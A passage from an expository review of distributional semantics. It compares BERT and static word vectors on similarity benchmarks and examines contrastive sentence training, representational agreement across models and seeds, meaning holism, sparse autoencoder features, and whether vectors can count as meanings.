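Other comparisons give mixed results. Ethayarajh replaced the average with the first principal component of a word's vectors, the single direction that best fits them. The resulting vectors from the lower layers of BERT and ELMo often beat GloVe and fastText, a static model that builds word vectors from short strings of letters. *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (2020) covered six languages and found that models trained on one language matched or beat fastText at similarity, analogies and recognising relations between words. Multilingual BERT did substantially worse. But in a large 2022 comparison, Alessandro Lenci and colleagues found that static models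 beat averaged BERT vectors on most tasks that present words without context.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of static model. Mickus and colleagues found that BERT beat word2vec on MEN with a score of 0.705, but other researchers have reported 0.801 for GloVe on the same dataset.

### Several vectors per word

Chronis and Erk (2020), in *When is a bishop not like a rook?*, kept some of the differences between a word's uses that averaging all its vectors would remove. They ran up to 100 sentences per word through the smaller BERT, grouped the word's vectors into clusters, and averaged each cluster. They measured the similarity of two words as the highest cosine between any cluster average of one and any cluster average of the other. "Bishop" can then be close to "rabbi" through its religious uses and to "rook" through chess, without making "rabbi" and "rook" close to each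 other.

| Benchmark | Measures | Best static model | BERT clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | similarity | 0.563 | 0.605 |
| SimVerb-3500 | similarity | 0.364 | 0.528 |
| WordSim-353, similarity part | similarity | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness part | relatedness | 0.681 | 0.653 |
| MEN | relatedness | 0.801 | 0.781 |
| YP-130 (verbs) | relatedness | 0.535 | 0.711 |

BERT's clusters outscored static models on all three similarity benchmarks, but static models did better on two of the three relatedness benchmarks. The static scores come from other publications, and Chronis and Erk didn't test whether the differences were significant, so the narrow wins are weak evidence. The clusters' gain over a single average is more convincing. They scored 0.605 on SimLex-999, compared with 0.513 for the best average from the same model, even though they used at most a fifth as many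 sentences per word.

For example, people rated the similarity of "cat" and "lion" at 6.75 out of 10. The predicted rating was 5.79 using a single average per word and 6.33 using clusters. The prediction improved because the best-matching clusters left out cats as pets and the phrase "lion's share", which had made the single averages less similar. One drawback of taking the highest cosine is that, with enough clusters, almost any two words will have a pair that happens to be close. Scores fell slightly when the number of clusters became large.

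Similarity scores peaked around the eighth of BERT's twelve layers, while relatedness scores peaked in the last. A researcher who picks a layer is therefore also choosing, perhaps without meaning to, whether closeness mainly reflects similarity or relatedness.

### Swapping words within a sentence

Ferret (2021), in *Using Distributional Principles for the Semantic Study of Contextual Language Models*, avoided averaging by comparing single occurrences of words in the same sentence. In a test sentence beginning "Since the 1946 disaster there have been 15 tsunami in the Pacific", Ferret replaced "disaster" with "catastrophe", "misfortune" and other candidates in turn, and ranked them by the cosine between their vectors and the original vector for "disaster". Because the surrounding words are identical, differences in context can't affect the ranking.

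The test covered 5,241 nouns in about 41,000 sentences whose words people had labelled with WordNet senses. Each noun had on average 28 candidates, including ten neighbours from a static model. This is how often each kind of candidate came first, in per cent:

| Kind of candidate | Random order | ELMo, input layer | BERT, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym ("catastrophe") | 5.3 | 30.9 | 36.7 |
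| More general word ("misfortune") | 6.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| More specific word ("tsunami") | 14.5 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| Other word under the same general term ("misadventure") | 29.5 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Other static neighbour | 44.0 | 46.6 | 32.3 |

BERT ranked a synonym first seven times as often as expected by chance, and Ferret concludes that it leans towards similarity rather than relatedness. But most of that preference doesn't require context. ELMo's input layer, which computes a word's vector from its spelling alone, still ranked a synonym first 30.9 per cent of the time. Some of the top-ranked static neighbours were opposites, such as "inaction" for "action", so this kind of similarity includes antonyms.

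The preference weakened when Ferret averaged each word's vectors over ten ordinary sentences. A synonym was the nearest neighbour for 18.6 per cent of nouns in the static model, and for 21.4 per cent after Ferret reordered the same neighbours using BERT's layer 8. One reason is that the synonyms in the first test matched the sense used in the sentence, whereas an average mixes all of a word's senses. BERT also split about half the words in the second test into subwords.

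BERT did worse on a harder version of the substitution test. Marcos Garcia used sentences like "we're going to the airport by coach", in which both the synonym "bus" and a different word, "bicycle", would fit. According to *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), BERT placed the synonym closer to the original word in fewer than half of the cases, while a static model did so in more than half. Many of Ferret's candidates probably fitted their sentences badly, so BERT may have been partly detecting which words belonged there, which doesn't help when both words fit.

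### Why averaged BERT vectors did badly on sentences

People can also rate pairs of sentences. The simplest sentence vector is the average of its word vectors, and here BERT did worse than a much older static model. In *Sentence-BERT* (2019), Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych compared several methods on seven collections of rated sentence pairs. The table gives the average rank correlation, multiplied by 100, and adds two results on the same collections from *SimCSE* (2021), by Tianyu Gao and colleagues:

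| Sentence vectors | Average score |
|---|---|
| BERT, vector of the start marker | 29.2 |
| BERT, average of the word vectors | 54.8 |
| GloVe, average of the word vectors | 61.3 |
| InferSent | 65.0 |
| Sentence-BERT | 74.9 |
| SimCSE, without labelled data | 76.3 |
| SimCSE, with labelled data | 81.6 |

GloVe has an advantage because its training directly adjusts the word vectors until their dot products match the logarithms of co-occurrence counts. BERT's training doesn't score distances between vectors, so a few large coordinates can dominate the cosine.

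If this explanation is right, rescaling the vectors should recover much of the loss, and it does. On the STS benchmark, one of the seven collections, averaged BERT scored 46.4 and averaged GloVe 58.0. The corrections by Li and colleagues raised BERT's score by up to 18 points, enough to overtake GloVe. On SICK-R, averaged BERT had already beaten GloVe, by 58.4 to 53.8.

### How contrastive training changes the distances

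Sentence-BERT starts from a trained BERT and runs two sentences through it separately, averaging the output vectors for each sentence to get u and v. A classifier then uses u, v and the absolute differences between their coordinates to predict whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Training on about a million such pairs adjusts both BERT and the classifier. Because the classifier can use the coordinate differences, BERT learns to make them informative about how the sentences are related.

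SimCSE trains the cosines directly. In the version without labels, each sentence goes through BERT twice. BERT's training includes dropout, which sets random numbers inside the network to zero, so the two passes give slightly different vectors, h and h⁺. For sentence i, the training minimises:

loss = −log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / sum over j of exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) ]

The sum covers all the sentences in a batch, and τ is a constant set to 0.05. This method, called contrastive training, pulls the two versions of a sentence together and pushes different sentences apart.

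If the two versions have a cosine of 0.95 and each of 63 other sentences has a cosine of 0.85 with the first version, the fraction in the brackets is 0.105 and the loss is large. If the other cosines fall to 0.45, the fraction rises to 0.997 and the loss almost disappears. Training can therefore reduce the loss by spreading the other sentences out, without bringing the two versions any closer.

The better scores depend on which sentences are near one another. A lower average cosine does not fully explain them, since the best model in Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno's study was still highly anisotropic after contrastive training.

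### Was the meaning already there?

The unlabelled version of SimCSE is the best evidence that BERT already captured similarity of meaning. It trains on a million Wikipedia sentences without labels showing which ones have similar meanings, yet the score for agreement with human judgements rises from the mid-50s to 76.3. The training never rewards placing a sentence near its paraphrase, and even penalises it if both are in the same batch, so BERT must already have been computing something that paraphrases share. The success of BERT-flow also supports this, because it transforms BERT's embeddings with a reversible function, which can rearrange information but can't add any.

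The benefit of labelled training also seems to depend on what BERT had already learned. InferSent was trained on the same kind of implication labels but started from GloVe vectors, and it scored 65.0, 3.7 points above averaged GloVe. Sentence-BERT scored 20.1 points above averaged BERT. The two networks differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but the labels alone evidently don't explain Sentence-BERT's result.

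Still, as with probes, the vectors can contain information that the distances between them don't reflect, and this was often the case in the original BERT. Some of the agreement with people also comes from labels. The labelled version of SimCSE is trained to place a sentence near those it implies and away from those that contradict it, a human distinction that word prediction doesn't require. Training on these labels raised the score by another 5.3 points. The success of these models therefore shows that BERT is a good starting point for a semantic space, but it can't validate the space BERT had before this extra training.

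### Categories and relations

Similarity ratings reduce the relationship between two words to one number, but human concepts have more structure. People know that a robin is a bird, that it has wings, and that it is a typical bird. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models with classic psychological data on how people sort things into categories. Clusters of the models' vectors matched the broad human categories well above chance, and BERT did surprisingly well against much larger models. But distances within a category agreed only weakly with people's judgements of how typical its members were. A space can therefore group robins and penguins as birds without reflecting that people consider robins more typical.

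Henlein and Mehler (2022), in *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?*, tested language models on everyday knowledge about objects: which rooms they belong in, which parts they have, and which actions people use them for. Static models did almost as well as contextual ones and sometimes better. Cosine similarity generally gave the worst results of all the methods, and a small neural classifier trained on the same vectors gave the best. As with sentences, the vectors contained information that cosine similarity did not capture.

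Cao and colleagues asked whether the words in a given relation to a target occupy their own region of the space. They used about 68,000 occurrences of nouns and trained a probe that scores each relation r for a pair of vectors w and v:

score = w · (Wᵣ v)

Wᵣ is a matrix of learned numbers for that relation. If it leaves v unchanged, the score is the ordinary dot product. No word in the test data appeared in training, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising words. They also trained the same probe on random vectors and subtracted its F1 score, which gives the following results (on a scale with a maximum of 1):

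| Second word is | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more general | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| more specific | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| the whole | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| a part | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| a synonym | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| an opposite | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| unrelated | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

ModernBERT is a recent successor to BERT, LLaDA generates text by gradually filling in masks, and Llama 3.1 predicts the next word. All three recognised unrelated pairs much better than any real relation. The static vectors did best on opposites. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the importance of the particular words, since "hot" is the opposite of "cold" but hardly of "chilly".

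The models also mostly failed a consistency test. If "bird" is more general than "robin", the probe should give the reverse relation when the words are swapped. The score for getting both orders right was at most 0.18 above chance for any relation and at most 0.02 for synonyms.

Cao and colleagues go too far in treating the synonym result as possible evidence against the idea that meaning can be learned from distribution alone. The probe had to tell synonyms apart from more general words, more specific words and opposites, all of which a distributional model should also place nearby. It could fail even if every word's synonyms were its nearest neighbours. Synonyms also made up only 7 per cent of the pairs, which makes a high F1 score harder to reach. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to infer from the space how two words are related.

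The models relied on different sources of information. For more general words, hiding the target word lowered ModernBERT's score by 0.11, and disrupting its use of context lowered it by 0.15. Llama's score fell by 0.17 and 0.06, so its representation of this relation depends more on the target word than on the surrounding sentence.

### What a correlation can establish

A space unrelated to meaning should score about zero on these benchmarks, and BERT's averaged vectors score far above that. The correlations are good evidence that distances between words depend partly on meaning, but weaker evidence that the distances are accurate.

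A space can correlate well with human similarity ratings by separating similar pairs from dissimilar ones, even if it doesn't distinguish close synonyms from loose ones. Suppose half the pairs in a benchmark are similar and half are not. A space that separates the two halves perfectly but orders the pairs within each half at random would have a rank correlation of about 0.75, higher than any BERT score on SimLex-999. Real benchmarks spread their pairs more evenly over the scale, but few studies report scores separately for the similar pairs, where the finer distinctions matter.

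RG65 has only 65 word pairs, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.73 runs from about 0.59 to 0.82. BERT's lead over word2vec on this benchmark could therefore easily be due to chance.

The choice of layer can even reverse a result. Chronis and Erk tested the idea that abstract words vary more across contexts than concrete ones. In BERT's upper layers, abstract words did have more scattered vectors, with a correlation of up to −0.264 between concreteness and scatter. In the lower layers, the correlation was positive, which would be evidence against the idea.

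Nor do correlations for averaged vectors validate the distance between two individual uses of "dog", since averaging hides the effects of position and context.

Human similarity ratings also vary with context. Douglas Medin and colleagues found in 1993 that people judge "black" and "white" to be highly dissimilar on their own, but more similar when they also see a pair like "black" and "red", which reminds them that black and white are both colours without a hue. Chronis and Erk take this as a reason to use several vectors per word, since each word in a pair is part of the context for the other. A benchmark uses one set of instructions and one selection of pairs, so a model whose scores don't match its ratings may match the same people's ratings under different instructions or with different pairs.

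## Whether different layers and models share one space

The distances discussed so far are between vectors from the same layer of the same model. But BERT's eighth and twelfth layers give "dog" different coordinates, and a second BERT trained in the same way gives it different coordinates again. A finding about the one BERT that Google released might be an accident of that model, so Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained the smaller BERT 25 times, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training text. On most tasks Google's model scored within the range of the 25, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions.

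Coordinate 300 in one of these models has no particular connection to coordinate 300 in another, so a cosine between vectors from two models doesn't measure similarity in meaning. Yet if the vectors represent meaning, all 25 models should represent roughly the same meaning of "dog".

### The instability objection

Philosophers argued about a version of this problem long before BERT. Meaning holism is the view that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another. A distributional model is holistic in this sense, because a word's vector comes from its relations to other words. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore's objection to holism goes roughly as follows:

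1. A word's meaning depends on its relations to all the other words in a person's language.
2. No two people have the same vocabulary and beliefs, so these relations always differ somewhat.
3. Any difference in the relations makes a difference to the meaning.
4. So no two people mean the same thing by any word.
5. Communication requires speaker and hearer to attach the same meaning to a word.
6. So if holism is true, nobody ever communicates.

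Fodor and Lepore reject holism because people evidently do communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) adds that holism would also make disagreement impossible. Under holism, if one person believes that dogs make good pets and another denies it, they mean different things by "dog", so they have no single claim to disagree about. By the same reasoning, no two of the 25 BERTs would share a single meaning.

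Step 3 is open to doubt because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it assumes that every change in what determines a meaning also changes the meaning. Two slightly different patterns of use could determine the same meaning, just as two sets of exam marks can have the same average.

Many holists dispute step 5 instead and say that similar meanings are enough. Fodor and Lepore object that any two things are similar in some respect, so the holist has to say which respect matters. Closeness in a vector space doesn't settle this, because two words can be close in one space and far apart in another, and distances within one space don't provide a way to compare two spaces. The appeal to similarity may also be circular. Two people may mean similar things by "cat" because both believe that cats make good pets, but they share that belief only if they also mean the same by "pets".

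### Neighbours instead of coordinates

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, reply that a word's meaning is represented by which words are near it, not by its location. Those neighboring words can be compared between spaces, even spaces with different numbers of dimensions.

A rotated space shows the difference. Take three words in two dimensions and turn the whole space by about 53 degrees, which sends each point (x, y) to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y):

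| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| pooch | (4, 3) | (0, 5) |
| tax | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |

Every coordinate has changed, but the cosines are the same in both spaces: 0.8 for "dog" and "pooch", 0.6 for "pooch" and "tax", and 0 for "dog" and "tax". Each word therefore keeps its neighbours. Straight-line distances are also unchanged. City-block distance, which adds up the differences between coordinates, does change, falling from 10 to 8 between "dog" and "tax". Grindrod and colleagues mistakenly say that it stays the same.

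To see how stable neighbours are when the language changes, they built models from a body of text, then rebuilt them after adding more text. One pair used counts of nearby words in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans* (522,000 words), with and without a Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words. The other pair used word2vec on 143 million words of Wikipedia, with and without 21 million words from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

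| Word | Uses in the original text | Uses added | Nearest neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| know | 1,405 | 3 | 9 of 9, in the same order |
| glass | 2 | 5 | 0 of 9 |
| can | very common | not given | 10 of 10, last two swapped |
| atomism | 9 | 662 | 7 of 10 |

All the cosines for "know" shifted slightly, the one with "understand" from 0.95231 to 0.95284, but its list of neighbours stayed the same. This directly answers step 3, since many different sets of cosines produce the same list. The neighbours of "glass" changed from words like "chandeliers" and "prisms" to "saucer" and "waiter", because Hemingway's story is set in a café, where the glasses are for drinking. Grindrod and colleagues consider this sensitivity a virtue. They conclude that a word resists change roughly in proportion to how often and how consistently people use it.

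The result for "atomism" suggests that consistent usage matters a good deal. Nearly 99 per cent of the word's uses in the enlarged text were new, yet it kept most of its neighbours, presumably because both sources used it to discuss philosophy. But this evidence covers only four words. Word2vec also starts from random values, and Grindrod and colleagues report no repeat runs on the same text, so some of the change in "atomism" may be due to chance.

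They don't say how many neighbours two speakers must share to understand each other. They suggest that communication succeeds by degrees and that failures show up in practice, as when someone who said yes to peas is served marrowfat peas. That seems reasonable. A harder problem is that the lists match words by spelling. This avoids the circle about "cat" and "pets", since we can see that "understand" is on both lists without knowing what it means. But if one community used "hot" for cold things and "cold" for hot things, the lists for both words might barely change, because the two words share most of their neighbours. Matching lists are good evidence that two systems arrange the same words in the same way, but that falls slightly short of showing that they mean the same things by those words.

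### From words to occurrences

These tests used one vector for each word type. Grindrod and colleagues regard contextual models as holistic for the same reasons, but they didn't test whether the neighbours of individual occurrences of a word are stable.

Comparing two models is no harder with individual occurrences of a word than with word types, since a researcher can run the same sentences through both models and check whether "bank" in a given sentence has the same neighbours in each. It is much harder to compare occurrences in different sentences within one model. "Dog" in a sentence about the police and "dog" in one about a lapdog will have different neighbours, and a researcher can't tell from the neighbours alone whether the word's meaning changed or only its context. Word-type vectors average over thousands of uses, which removes most such variation.

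The neighbours of an occurrence also depend on what else is in the sample. If someone adds ten near-copies of the sentence in which "dog" occurs, the new occurrences of "dog" will probably replace the whole list of neighbours, although neither the original vector nor its meaning has changed. There is no fixed set of sentences to draw neighbours from, as there more or less is with a vocabulary. One solution is to find which word types have average vectors nearest to the occurrence. However, Mickus and colleagues found that a quarter of occurrences in BERT's last layer were closer to another word type's average than to their own.

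Contextual vectors may even help the holist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Akeel Bilgrami argues that only some of a person's beliefs matter in any one conversation. Two people may believe very different things about sugar, but when one offers it to the other with coffee, only their beliefs about its sweetness, colour and texture are relevant, and they agree about those. If contextual vectors work like this, two models should represent "sugar" more similarly in a given sentence than in general, which would be easy to test.

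### Comparing layers, seeds and models

Researchers have several ways to measure how well two spaces agree. The closest to Grindrod and colleagues' proposal is neighbour overlap, for which You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, give the formula:

overlap = average over all items of (number of neighbours shared by the two spaces / k)

Here k is the length of each list. "Know" would score 1 and "glass" 0. Other measures compare all the distances or similarities at once.

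*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) compared the word vectors that BERT, ELMo, XLNet and the GPT models produce for the same text. Different models had little in common when each coordinate was compared with its closest match in another model. But whole layers were fairly similar across models under a measure that ignores the choice of coordinates. Rotation would produce this pattern. Adjacent layers were the most alike, and lower layers agreed better across models than upper ones, probably because they are closer to the input words. Untrained networks of the same design also resembled one another, so shared design accounts for some of the similarity.

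The MultiBERTs allow a cleaner comparison because they differ only in their random seeds. In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) fitted functions that map one model's sentence averages onto another's, then measured the remaining distance. This distance was about 0.02 in each of the first six layers and rose to over 0.06 in the upper ones. Further training on a task raised it to as much as 0.12. So the upper layers, which mix in the most context, also vary most between training runs.

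They then replaced the last-layer vectors of one trained classifier with translated vectors from another and checked whether it still worked (accuracy in per cent):

| Translation | Implication | Sentiment | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 33.6 | 50.4 | 52.9 |
| Linear map | 37.2 | 54.1 | 45.9 |
| Unrestricted neural network | 29.6 | 64.3 | 53.6 |
| Invertible neural network | 75.8 | 74.0 | 86.3 |

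If these spaces were rotated copies of one another, the linear map should have done well, because a rotation is a linear map. The invertible network can bend and stretch the space as long as no two points merge. Its success is evidence that the models contain much the same information, but it doesn't show that words keep their neighbours. The unrestricted network got closer to the target vectors than the invertible one but still mostly failed, so a small distance to the target doesn't prove that a translation is good.

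The distance between two models also reveals little about how differently they behave. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared copies of a smaller BERT trained with different random seeds. In the lowest seven layers, three common measures of distance had rank correlations of only 0.11 to 0.35 with differences in the models' performance on a test involving antonyms.

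Results for next-word predictors are a little more encouraging. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty training runs, found that word representations remained similar across seeds, though it used probes rather than distances. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that the static input vectors of related models often have similar relative orientations, and that words tend to have similar neighborhoods across these models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared predictions rather than vectors. It found that models with different seeds came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent words and function words, much as Grindrod and colleagues would expect.

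Many high similarity scores between models are inflated. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that measures based on all distances or correlations score above zero even for unrelated spaces, and that the error grows with the number of coordinates relative to the number of items. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers raises the score further. Neighbour overlap, the share of an item's k nearest neighbours that two spaces have in common, is inflated much less. For n items, unrelated spaces score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,001 items.

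Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the items in one space many times to measure how much similarity chance alone would produce, and corrected for it. Earlier studies had reported that image and language models become more alike as they grow. After the correction, this trend largely disappeared in measures that compare whole spaces. The models still placed the same items near each other, but at different distances.

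You and colleagues object that this comparison changes two things at once, because the measures of the whole space depended on distances and neighbour overlap doesn't. They added a measure that covers the whole space but ignores distances. It connects all the items by the shortest possible network of links and counts the links that two models share. Larger models agreed more on these links too, so the agreement isn't only local. When You and colleagues also required the distances to match, it weakened. They gave each shared link a weight:

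weight = exp(−|log(distance in one space / distance in the other)| / τ)

The test first puts the distances on a common scale. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. At τ = 1, a distance twice as long in one model still gets a weight of 0.5. At τ = 0.01, which the paper calls moderate, a mismatch of 1 per cent cuts the weight to 0.37, and one of 10 per cent cuts it almost to zero. Few people would expect two separately trained models to agree that closely, so the collapse at this setting is unsurprising.

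Both studies compared image models with language models, and two BERT models should agree more closely than an image model and a language model do. Still, the studies' results support Grindrod and colleagues' choice to use neighbours rather than locations, and they count against semantic isometry, which requires distances to be preserved from one model to another.

### Translating without paired texts

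If two spaces have the same structure, we should be able to align them without knowing which points correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for models that represent each passage as a single vector. They took a million passages for one model and a million different ones for another, and trained a translator between the two spaces. Training rewarded the translator for three things: producing vectors that a second network couldn't distinguish from real ones, returning a vector to its starting point after translating it to the other space and back, and preserving the similarities between passages.

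The translator was tested on batches of 8,192 new passages. For models built on different base networks, the translated vector was closest to the correct passage 82 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent without translation. Three of the models were built on BERT, and their vectors nearly always matched without translation, so those pairs are not evidence that separately trained spaces converge.

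Cosine alone would have made the translator and a simpler matching method look equally good between two of the models, GTR and E5. Both methods produced vectors with an average cosine of 0.83 with the correct ones, but the translator found the right passage 84 per cent of the time, while the simpler method never did.

This is the best evidence that separate models share a structure, and it partly answers the worry about spelling, since the translator had no labels to match. But on medical records, accuracy between different base networks fell to between 1 and 60 per cent, and with CLIP, a model trained partly on images, it ranged from 0 to 72 per cent. With only 10,000 vectors from one of the models, the method failed almost completely. Embedding models are also designed to place texts with similar meanings close together, so the result may not hold for single words in an ordinary BERT.

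### Meanings built from parts

Other research suggests that neighbours may be irrelevant. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce a language model's vectors through a very wide hidden layer, in which only a few units may be active at once. Each unit stands for a direction in the model's space, called a feature, and many features respond to something recognisable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each vector is then roughly a sum of features.

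In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) calls the resulting theory the feature composition view. On this view, the meaning of "king" might consist of features like masculine, royal and leader. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the context would remove the feature ferocious from "lion" and add cuddly. If different models contained the same features, they could share meanings even where their neighbours differed, and the instability problem would mostly go away.

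Grindrod doesn't think the features are parts of meaning. Someone could print every English word, cut each sheet into ten strips, and reuse the strips to rebuild many words, but the strips would have nothing to do with what the words mean. The features also don't look like basic meanings. When a small model processed "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, by far the strongest feature was one for "grow" and its other forms, which does little to explain what makes up the meaning of "grow". A random sample from Google's Gemma 2 included features for air conditioning systems, sports injuries and a keyword in computer code.

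Larger autoencoders make this worse. One had 4,096 features, and a later one had up to 34 million, far more than the number of words in the vocabulary. Training autoencoders to use few features at a time also produces strange features, such as one for "women's names other than Lily", or one for "blue square" instead of separate features for "blue" and "square".

This is a good argument against treating current features as the basic units of meaning, but a weaker one against composition in general, because newer training methods reduce some of these problems. Training runs also agree to some extent. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) trained autoencoders with different random seeds on one small model, Qwen3.5-2B, and compared the groups of words they produced. Where two runs agreed on a word, a third recovered it 72 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with 43 to 49 per cent for a method based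 on nearest neighbours. The complete groups still varied from run to run, which makes it harder to treat them as fixed parts of meaning.

Grindrod proposes keeping the holistic network and adding the features to it as points alongside the words, since features with similar meanings also lie close together. But there is always another direction between any two directions, so the network could need infinitely many points. Grindrod answers that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between those for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, although one of Anthropic's models has both features and they lie close together. That is probably right, but it relies on our sense of what is meaningful to decide which points belong in a network that was supposed to explain meaning. Grindrod's answer is also less convincing for contextual vectors, because a new sentence can use a word in a way that falls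 between two familiar uses.

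## Whether a distributional vector can be a meaning

Even if two models gave every word the same neighbours, a philosopher could still doubt that their vectors are meanings. Vectors seem to leave out truth and reference, and a model trained only on text seems to have no way of connecting words to things. A point in a space may also be the wrong kind of object to be a meaning. How damaging these objections are depends largely on what a meaning has to do, and the two sides often disagree about that without noticing.

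### Truth, entailment and reference

Formal semantics, the main rival to the distributional approach, explains meaning through reference and truth. Take "The red cat is chasing a mouse", an example from Westera and Boleda (2019), in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*. A formal semanticist would translate it into something like this:

there is exactly one x such that Red(x) and Cat(x), and some y such that Mouse(y) and Chase(x, y)

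"Red" stands for the set of red things, "cat" for the set of cats, and "chase" for the set of pairs in which the first thing chases the second. "A red cat is chasing a mouse" is true in a situation that contains an x that is both red and a cat, and a y that is a mouse, where x is chasing y. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is, so this one entails "Something is chasing a mouse."

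A set of word vectors contains no cats, no mice and no truth values. Millière describes the two approaches as complementary. Formal semantics is good at negation and words like "every" but has little to say about what "cat" and "dog" have in common, and for vectors it is the other way round. The argument against vectors is then short:

1. A theory of what words mean must explain reference, truth and entailment.
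2. Word vectors don't explain them.
3. So word vectors are at best part of a theory of meaning.

Many researchers have tried to get around the second premise by combining vectors with logic. Westera and Boleda accept it and reject the first. They distinguish expression meaning, what a word means in the language, from speaker meaning, what someone conveys by using it on one occasion. A speaker can use "the red cat" for a cat with orange fur or for one that somebody has painted, and in the right setting a sentence containing the phrase could describe a red car driving behind a motorbike. They summarize their view as "words do not refer, speakers do." They hold that common use in the community is enough to explain how someone can use "cat" to talk about a cat.

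Expression meaning then only has to provide a starting point that all the uses share. Westera and Boleda doubt that any definition could do this. The typical use can't do it either, because some uses depart from it. "Jack and Jill got married" usually conveys that they married each other, but a speaker can add "to their respective childhood friends" without contradiction. The uses of a word share only the fact that they are uses of that word. Westera and Boleda therefore take its meaning to be an abstraction over all of them, which is what a word vector provides.

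The vector for "cat" summarises occurrences of the word, not encounters with cats, so it represents a concept of the word. Being a cat entails being an animal, but this entailment doesn't carry over to concepts of the words, because the word "cat" is not the word "animal". On this view, adjusting vectors to reflect entailment may make them more useful, but it makes them a worse model of expression meaning.

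The reply is hard to refute, perhaps too hard. Anyone who knows English would agree that Tom is unmarried if he is a bachelor, and this judgment doesn't seem to depend on any particular speaker. Westera and Boleda attribute such intuitions to what a stereotypical speaker would mean. Nobody can consider a sentence without imagining some use of it, so it's hard to think of an intuition that would count against their view.

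Westera and Boleda's view makes a vector a better candidate for meaning partly by counting more things as meaning, which also creates a problem for anyone who wants a semantic space. If a word's meaning is an abstraction over all its uses, it is unclear what to leave out. Westera and Boleda include a word's register. A word's frequency and the position in a sentence where it tends to occur are also facts about its use, yet most researchers treat their influence on cosine as an error.

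### The status of an occurrence vector

Westera and Boleda defend only vectors that stay the same in every context. BERT has some, the static vectors it looks up at the start, and Westera and Boleda point out that any network that takes words as input must have something similar. An average of a word's vectors over thousands of occurrences would presumably also qualify. The vector for "cat" in one sentence does not qualify, so it needs some other justification.

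Emerson (2020), in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, suggests reading BERT's input vectors as standing meanings and its contextual vectors as occasion meanings. This distinction comes from the philosopher François Recanati. A standing meaning is independent of context, and an occasion meaning belongs to one use.

Westera and Boleda leave room for something like an occurrence vector to model speaker meaning. They describe networks that receive a picture and a description and have to find the object described. Such a network combines word vectors with the image to produce a representation of the intended object, and Westera and Boleda count that representation as speaker meaning.

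BERT can't represent speaker meaning in full, because it computes the same vectors whenever it receives the same text. Suppose two people in different houses each write "The cat is on the sofa again." They mean different cats, and one of them may be referring to a lazy teenager. BERT's vector for "cat" is identical in both cases, so it can't contain the difference between the two speaker meanings. An earlier sentence about unfinished homework would help, but text rarely settles everything that the situation does. The networks that work with pictures also learn from examples of what speakers intended, whereas BERT learned which words fit a given context.

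It isn't clear that single words have speaker meanings. Westera and Boleda doubt that they do in general, yet BERT computes a vector for every occurrence of words like "the" and "is".

An occurrence vector seems to fall between expression meaning and speaker meaning. At best, it represents what a reader who had only the text could work out about how the writer is using the word. This goes beyond expression meaning because it can distinguish the animal sense of "mouse" from the computer sense. It also suggests comparing the vectors with the judgments of people who had only the text, such as Trott and Bergen's raters, who judged a word's uses in pairs of short sentences.

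### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that BERT and models like it can't learn meaning at all. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth, and meaning as a relation:

M = the set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that e can evoke

To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it, and intents concern things outside language, as in "Open the window!" Bender and Koller also recognise conventional meanings, which stay constant across contexts, but require that these connect to the world as well, for example by being true or false of it. The argument runs:

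1. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language.
2. A language model learns only from forms.
3. Forms alone don't contain enough information to learn the relation.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning.

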